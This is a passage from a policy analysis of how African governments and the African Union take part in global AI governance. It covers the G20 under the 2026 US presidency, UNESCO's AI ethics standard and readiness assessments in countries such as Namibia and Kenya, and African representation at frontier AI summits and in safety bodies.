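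The ministry published these figures as plans days after the summit, without giving a budget, funder or completion date. Other African schemes that South Africa promoted that year had stronger institutional or financial backing. The AU and the African Development Bank jointly host a trade and investment agenda. The Compact with Africa, a scheme to attract private investment that began under Germany's G20 presidency, entered a second phase with a fund at the World Bank and a small initial contribution of €10 million from Germany and its partners, according to Ramburuth and colleagues.

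The Initiative had a low profile in the AU's G20 work in 2026. The AU did not mention it in its account of an April retreat in Malabo, Equatorial Guinea, where member states prepared for the American presidency. *How the African Union Is Navigating the United States' G20 Presidency* (Alfaro-Pelico, 2026), a review from the think tank ORF America, does not mention it either. Training may be going ahead under UNESCO's own programmes, but the AU does not seem to have used its G20 seat to press for the rest of the Initiative.

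### South Africa shut out

The United States did not invite South Africa to G20 meetings in 2026. Trump had accused South Africa's government of persecuting the white minority. Naharnet's *Why the Trump administration has barred South Africa from the G20 summit* (2026), an Associated Press story, calls that claim baseless. The two governments had also disagreed over the handover of the G20 presidency in Johannesburg. The United States offered to send a local embassy official, but South Africa refused to let its president hand over to someone so junior.

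Ramburuth and colleagues argue that removing a member requires the consent of all the others, and that any future host could now exclude a country it has quarrelled with. The AU should worry about exclusion too, because full membership was meant to end its dependence on the host's invitation, and South Africa had been a member since the G20 began in 1999.

The AU protested but kept attending. Belobe told the Malabo retreat that the AU had raised the exclusion through diplomatic channels and that it could undermine the G20's consensus principle. She also wanted Africa to get "maximum value" from the American G20 presidency. Paul-Simon Handy of the Institute for Security Studies said South Africa has helped the AU behind the scenes to frame its contributions and organise its G20 meetings. The retreat produced a roadmap for the AU's participation, but the AU does not appear to have published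 it, so outsiders cannot check the results against its aims.

### AI under the American presidency

The United States kept AI on the G20 agenda, but for a different purpose. It built its year around growth, deregulation, energy, trade and innovation, and moved AI into an Innovation Working Group. There the AU argued that the useful question for Africa was how much technology its economies can absorb. According to Alfaro-Pelico, the AU said that AI in African hospitals or farms needs steady electricity, affordable internet, local data and tests in African languages before it needs the best models. The AU asked for flexible intellectual property rules, supervised trials of new products (regulatory sandboxes) and technical standards that small firms can meet.

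These requests suited an American agenda of deregulation better than a demand for subsidised chips would have, and they may also have been easier to win. But Alfaro-Pelico's list of the AU's requests omits access to computing power, the main focus of the 2025 text.

G20 innovation ministers met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 1 and 2 September 2026. Beforehand, a White House official said the United States would ask members not to build new institutions for governing AI, according to The Next Web's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*. Unlike South Africa's AI task force, the ministers reached full agreement, as the U.S. Department of Commerce announced in *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026). They backed principles that favour existing regulators and rules aimed at demonstrated harms, according to TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid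 New AI Regulators* (2026). TechRepublic reports that all 20 G20 nations signed, which is hard to reconcile with South Africa's exclusion.

The AI Prosperity Objectives, a separate text (G20, 2026), began with productivity, competitiveness and industrial growth. African governments also want industry, so they can use some of this. The G20's position on regulators is harder for the AU, which as a member was presumably part of the consensus. African governments had disagreed about regulation in Geneva two months earlier, and the AU had no common position to settle it.

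### The Miami summit and after

G20 leaders are due to meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026. The American guest list leaves out South Africa and adds Poland, according to The Rio Times' *US Drops South Africa From G20 Invites* (2026). The heads of the IMF, the World Bank, the UN and other organisations would also be absent, according to *IMF, World Bank, UN and others not invited to G20 summit* (Fitzgerald and Massoud, 2026), published on 3 December. Under the AU's rules, its seat belongs to the president of Burundi, who would speak for the whole continent without the lenders the AU most wants to reform or the UN agencies that support its AI plans.

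Several of those involved are already looking ahead to the G20 after the Miami summit. Belobe spoke in April of "the restoration of regular order" under Britain, which takes over the presidency in 2027, and South Africa says it will attend the British summit. The Institute for Security Studies sees a risk in waiting, because a quiet year could become the baseline for what Africa expects from the G20.

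The advice to the AU is mostly about staffing and focus. Alfaro-Pelico wants a permanent G20 coordination unit with staff seconded from national finance ministries, because every presidency now opens "with the same scramble". SAIIA recommends making two or three core requests a year, backed by technical experts and repeated at the G20, the UN and the development banks. AI would have to compete with debt, energy and trade to be one of them. The Assembly's list of priorities was meant to last three years, so it should be due for renewal around when Britain takes over the G20 presidency.

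## UNESCO's ethics standard and access to frontier AI forums

UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, gives every member state one vote, and 54 of its members are African. African governments helped write its AI ethics standard and received a good deal of advice on applying it, but UNESCO has no authority over the companies that build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Those companies attend the summits on frontier AI, where the host government chooses the guests. The first summits included only a few African governments.

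### How UNESCO wrote its standard

UNESCO's member states adopted the Recommendation on the ethics of AI, a non-binding global standard, on 23 November 2021. UNESCO had appointed an expert group in March 2020. Because of the pandemic, the group worked online until early May to produce a first draft. UNESCO planned to consult on the draft in June and July before the experts revised it (UNESCO, 2020). Governments negotiated the text in 2021.

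Africans had influence at both stages. Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, a philosopher at the University of Pretoria, chaired the expert group, and African governments could propose amendments on the same terms as France or China. Their specific contributions to the wording are harder to identify. One of the text's four values, living in "peaceful, just and interconnected societies", is close to the southern African idea of ubuntu, in which a person is a person through other people, but it also fits many other traditions.

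The United States had no vote because it had left UNESCO in 2018. It rejoined in 2023 and is due to leave again at the end of December 2026. UNESCO's membership is nearly universal, but it can still lack the government with the most influence over frontier developers.

Under the Recommendation, governments should protect human rights from an AI system's design to its disposal, and keep AI out of social scoring and mass surveillance. They should also write policies for fields such as gender and the environment. Importantly for African researchers, governments should encourage companies to share data with scientists, especially in poorer countries. Governments face no penalty for ignoring the Recommendation. UNESCO's head at the time, Audrey Azoulay, said that states would apply the standard "at their level" and that UNESCO would ask them to report regularly, according to Global Issues' *193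 countries adopt the first global agreement* (2021).

### The Readiness Assessment, step by step

Member states also told UNESCO to develop a tool to assess how prepared a country is to apply the standard. UNESCO's *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023) is a long questionnaire covering law, society and culture, science and education, the economy, and infrastructure. Some questions require judgement, such as whether the government tells people when an AI system profiles them. Others require a number, such as the distance in kilometres to the nearest data centre. Another question is whether the government has attached a budget to its national AI strategy, which is a good indication of whether it intends to carry the strategy out.

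The process normally runs as follows, though UNESCO adapts it to the country and the money available:

1. A government asks for an assessment, or UNESCO's field office proposes one.
2. UNESCO secures backing from senior politicians, so that ministries will hand over information, and forms a national team of officials, academics, companies and civil society.
3. A local consultant or research organisation coordinates the team and fills in the questionnaire.
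4. At a launch event, UNESCO trains the team and agrees a timetable with it.
5. The team may meet halfway through to find missing data, and goes back to the politicians if a ministry is holding out.
6. A wider group comments on the draft report at a closing workshop, where UNESCO also presents a second tool for checking the ethical impact of individual AI systems.
7. UNESCO publishes the report with a roadmap of institutions and laws to build. The country can ask for a new assessment later.

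Outside donors pay for much of this work. According to UNESCO (2025), the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, an American charity, has supported assessments in 15 countries, and the European Commission is supporting pilots in 18. Japan has paid for several rounds aimed at Africa and small island states. This funding spares governments the cost but leaves them without full control over the timing.

### Which African countries have finished

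At least nine African countries have completed UNESCO's AI readiness assessment: Angola, Egypt, Kenya, Morocco, Namibia, Nigeria, Senegal, South Africa and Zimbabwe. The full number is probably higher. UNESCO was using the tool in more than 70 countries by November 2025, and the Global Center on AI Governance, an African research organisation, led assessments in nine countries in 2024. Ghana has started an assessment to inform its strategy, according to CADE's *Ghana launches UNESCO AI readiness assessment to guide ethical AI policy*. ITWeb Africa's *Malawi moves to strengthen AI ecosystem* reports that Malawi's assessment is part of a six-country programme in Southern Africa.

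According to UNESCO's summary of the Kenyan assessment, internet connectivity is 17% in rural areas and 44% in towns, and most of the country's nine data centres are in Nairobi. In Senegal, farming and environmental models trained on data from French-speaking cities worked poorly in the countryside and in local languages.

Headline scores are much less informative. UNESCO's national consultant presented Angola's results in June 2026. According to allAfrica's *Angola Is More Than 80% Prepared for Ethical Use of AI* (2026), the country was prepared on 50.9% of the indicators, partly prepared on 32.7% and unprepared on about 16%. The "more than 80%" adds the first two figures, so a half-finished policy counts as much as a finished one. The same month, Nigeria's government said at the launch of its own report that the country ranked best in Africa for AI governance, according to Whitehead (2026),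 in *Nigeria Ranks Best in Africa for AI Governance*. UNESCO says the assessment is not for ranking countries.

An assessment doesn't always come before the policy it is meant to inform. Nigeria adopted its national strategy in 2025 and launched its assessment report in 2026. Zimbabwe's assessment came first, in 2025, followed by a strategy for 2026 to 2030 that a UN official described as building on it, according to UN Zimbabwe's *Zimbabwe Unveils 2026–2030 AI Strategy to Advance Inclusive Digital Transformation*.

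### Namibia, from assessment to institute

Before UNESCO assessed Namibia, a national task force had reported in 2022 on new technologies and found weak infrastructure, too few skilled workers and unclear policy. Ministers from across Southern Africa had also met in Windhoek under UNESCO's auspices and called for data protection laws and better connectivity.

UNESCO published Namibia's assessment in 2025. CIPIT's *African Strategies for Tapping into Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, an analysis from a Kenyan research centre, identifies the split of responsibilities as a central problem. The ICT ministry, the education ministry, the research commission and the prime minister's office shared responsibility for digital policy, with overlapping duties and little coordination. A 2023 data protection bill and a cybercrime bill had not become law. The assessment recommended passing both, adopting AI-specific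 rules on transparency and bias, and creating a national institute.

*Why Namibia's AI future won't be found in a report*, a commentary in The Namibian, called the effort commendable but said it offered little new, since the institute and the other items had been on the country's to-do list for three or four years. In February 2026, Namibia still had no national AI strategy and the institute was only a proposal, according to the International Science Council (2026).

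The research commission opened the National Artificial Intelligence Institute on 23 September 2026 and organised it around four gaps from the assessment (Whitehead, 2026, *Namibia Opens National AI Institute Built Around Four Gaps*). The critic was right that the idea came before the assessment, since the task force had recommended it in 2022. But the institute opened within about a year of the assessment, so UNESCO's involvement may have helped, though the timing alone can't prove it. Opening an institute is also easier than enforcing a data protection regime.

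Egypt was much more advanced but also had further to go. Mohamed Farahat, the lead expert on its assessment, still lists a comprehensive AI governance framework among the country's needs (Farahat (2026), in *Towards responsible use of artificial intelligence in science and research*).

### Kenya's 20,000 officials

Kenya has the largest training target connected with UNESCO's work in Africa. It aims to train 20,000 public officials by 2027, the same number as the G20's AI for Africa Initiative targets for civil servants and judicial staff combined. The training is a free online course on AI and digital government that UNESCO developed with the University of Oxford. The Kenya School of Government runs the course within DigiKen, a UN programme.

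The course began in November 2025 and was meant for fairly senior officials, according to the Joint SDG Fund's *Empowering Civil Servants*. By March 2026 its users included a financial auditor tightening checks on data quality and an assistant agricultural officer using digital tools to register farmers for subsidies, according to the Fund's *Kenya Accelerates Governance-Led AI Transformation* (2026). This is a funder's account that quotes only satisfied participants and gives no completion figures. In July the Fund's *Global Training in Kenya Strengthens Public Sector Leadership* (2026) repeated the target, again without saying how many people had finished.

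The UNESCO target looks achievable because 13,790 public servants completed another training programme at the same school in four months, according to the Kenya School of Government's *RCOC Sets the stage for Phase 2*. That programme, run with the UN Development Programme and Microsoft, covered AI and digital skills, and its trainees do not count towards the UNESCO target. Learning to use Microsoft's office assistant also serves a different purpose from learning when a ministry should refuse to buy an AI system.

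Training is a small part of what the UN offers on AI. At the Global Dialogue in July 2026, a UNESCO official reported 623 capacity-building initiatives across the UN system. She said the wider portfolio was mostly AI tools and research products, with about 500 of each, while training and reporting on outcomes came to 152 (United Nations).

### Who got into the summits

A government invited to a frontier AI summit can speak to the developers and to the states where they are based. The summit's host usually drafts the text that governments are asked to sign and circulates it beforehand, so attending or signing does not mean that a government helped to write it.

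The table covers the main political texts from the first three summits.

| Summit and text | Signatories | African states | African Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023: Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU | Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda | Did not sign |
| Seoul, May 2024: leaders' declaration | 10 countries and the EU | None | Did not sign |
| Seoul, May 2024: ministers' statement | 27 countries and the EU | Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda | Did not sign |
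| Paris, February 2025: statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | About 60 countries and organisations | Djibouti, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa | The AU Commission signed |

At the Seoul summit, the leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed the main declaration and a separate statement on the science of AI safety, while Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda joined only at the ministers' meeting a day later. The Paris summit was more open, and the AU Commission signed a summit declaration for the first time. But the United States and Britain refused to sign, so the declaration with the most African signatories lacked the country where most of the leading developers are based.

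India hosted the fourth summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the first in a developing country. More than 80 countries and organisations endorsed its declaration, this time including the United States and China. India also made African governments co-chairs of some of the working groups that prepared the summit, which gave them a say before the text was settled. Switzerland is due to hold the next summit in Geneva in June 2027, a month after the second Global Dialogue. An African government that wants to shape the text would have to approach the Swiss well before the summit.

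### The safety institutes and the Safety Report

Kenya has gone further into the technical work than any other African state. In November 2024 it became a founding member of the international network of AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. It was the only African member and had no dedicated institute when it joined. In late 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

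Kenya's membership has had at least one practical result. In a joint exercise published in June 2025, members tested two language models in ten languages, including Kiswahili. Without Kenya, it would probably not have covered an African language. The exercise was small and found that safeguards were generally a little weaker outside English.

The International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that came out of the Bletchley summit, has an expert panel whose members are nominated by governments. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were among the 30 countries with a nominee on the panel for the first full edition, published in January 2025. The panel comments on drafts, while the chair, Yoshua Bengio, and the writers decide what to include. Serving on the panel is closer to drafting than signing a summit declaration is, but members only advise on the evidence and do not vote on policy.

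The same three African countries, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, keep appearing in these forums. They are reasonable choices, with active digital ministries and, in Nigeria's case, Africa's largest population. But none of them holds an AU mandate there, and a host who invites them can claim African participation without the AU's other 52 members.

### Should the small forums let more countries in?

The basic argument for inclusion is that people should have some say over a technology that will affect them. A standard written by a dozen governments will reach everyone else through the products they buy, whether or not they agreed to it. António Guterres told the Global Dialogue that most nations "have had no say in decisions that will shape their futures" (United Nations). He also asked for common baselines for frontier systems and shared ways of checking risks.

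Africans also experience some harms earlier or in a different form. Jane Munga, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and a former adviser to Kenya's government, mentions the exploitation of people who label training data, state surveillance of government critics and security incidents involving AI agents (Munga). The African Observatory on Responsible AI also argues that AI poses different challenges for Africans than for people elsewhere. These harms bear on safety, because a safety test will be wrong if it ignores how people actually use a model, though most of them are not the catastrophic risks that the first summit emphasised.

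Language is the most convincing part of the case for African access to medium-sized technical bodies, because it affects the quality of their own results. The OECD's *AI governance in Africa* finds that most commercial systems are trained on too little African-language data, which makes them less accurate and less reliable. Masakhane, a community of African researchers, has built open benchmarks covering more than 100 African languages. A safety institute in London or Singapore could use these benchmarks without inviting any African minister, but it would still need people who know which dangerous requests are plausible in Hausa or Amharic and whether a model's refusal makes sense.

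Defenders of small forums can argue that they work faster. UNESCO took about 20 months from appointing its experts to adopting the Recommendation, and ChatGPT came out before it launched the assessment tool a year later. The summit governments produced the Bletchley and Seoul texts within seven months of each other. Small groups can also discuss details of dangerous capabilities that are too sensitive to share with 193 delegations. Only a few states can compel a frontier developer to act, so an agreement among them could have more effect than a declaration by all the others.

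The strongest argument for keeping the summits small is that a few countries can agree quickly. If the United States and China agreed on limits for their developers, Africa would benefit even without taking part. But the summits have not produced such an agreement. Their declarations are as voluntary as UNESCO's standard, which weakens the argument about speed, and two of the countries whose consent was supposed to justify keeping the group small refused to sign in Paris.

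Technical depth is a good reason to limit some meetings, such as working sessions on testing methods, where 55 African delegations would be too many. But it isn't a reason to exclude Africans with the relevant skills, or to leave the AU out of political sessions where nobody discusses anything secret. A small technical group can run the tests while a larger political group decides which risks and languages to test for. African governments would need to bring specific requests to the larger group, which they have not yet done as a bloc.

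### What African governments want from frontier AI

Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda signed the Bletchley Declaration, accepting that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". African governments have said much less about what should be done about that risk. At the Global Dialogue, most of them asked for computing power, skills and infrastructure. Eswatini came closest to demanding something that could constrain frontier developers when it called for enforceable law, but it did not propose a limit on what they may build.

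Senior officials from 12 African countries had a more practical discussion in Nairobi in March 2026, at a workshop that the OECD organised with French and British development agencies. The OECD's account puts development first throughout. It says success in farming depends more on soil and weather data, affordable prices and trusted advisers than on frontier models. It favours strengthening existing data protection and consumer laws before writing new ones, with stricter rules for uses such as health care and justice. Regulators in most of the countries still had little technical ability to assess AI-specific risks.

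Officials discussed whether to buy AI models or build them. Commercial models offer advanced abilities immediately, but officials worried about their cost, their accuracy and who would control the data. Egypt has developed Karnak, an Arabic model it uses in public administration, and Nigeria has Atlas, which covers its three main languages and Nigerian-accented English. Neither country is trying to match frontier models. Nigeria considers training at that scale often too expensive and prefers to spend on good data and specialised models.

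The OECD lists only two ways to influence systems that foreign companies run from abroad, both partial: taxing the companies' local revenue and attaching conditions to market access. An African government acting alone would struggle to make a large developer accept either. A condition shared by several large markets, such as published safety tests in major African languages, would be more credible and would give the AU a specific request to make in Geneva.

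This order of priorities makes sense when only 53% of people in sub-Saharan Africa have electricity, according to World Bank figures cited by Munga. But it leaves the discussion of severe risks to governments that may not think much about African hospitals or power grids when they decide what counts as severe.

### The AI for Good Global Commission

The AI for Good Global Commission, which Rwanda's president Paul Kagame co-chairs, dates from July 2026 and falls somewhere between the two routes. A UN agency runs it, but its members are selected leaders from governments, companies and international organisations, and most states have no seat. By Munga's count, Africa has the largest contingent of policymakers, including the AU's infrastructure commissioner and three digital ministers. The South African telecoms group MTN is also a member.

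The Commission's task is to find practical ways to build trust in AI, support responsible innovation and extend what people can do, but it cannot make rules. Munga judges its prospects by the record of its model, the Broadband Commission, which closed in 2025. In fifteen years, that body made more than seventy policy recommendations and helped start Giga, a project to connect schools to the internet. But it missed its target of getting everyone online, and only 36% of Africans use the internet.

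Her test is whether the new Commission can drive policy as well as draw attention to problems. She sets it five areas of work:

- closing the gap in computing power, data and skills, along with the gaps in electricity and connectivity underneath it
- raising money, where its corporate members could help to bring in private investment
- promoting standards and coordination between countries
- supporting useful applications in farming, health, education and climate, with young Africans building them
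- dealing with harms, including those to data workers and from surveillance

Munga also suggests that the Commission could avoid duplicating other bodies by proposing what governments and companies should do about the Scientific Panel's yearly findings, since the Panel itself may not prescribe policy.

Failure would be easiest to see in finance. The Commission's members include telecoms companies with large African businesses, and the $60 billion fund agreed in Kigali still lacks contributors. If Kagame and the AU commissioner cannot persuade fellow members to make a specific investment, Munga's comparison with the Broadband Commission will seem too favourable. The Commission can do less about standards and harms, because it has no authority over the developers and many of its members sell the services in question.
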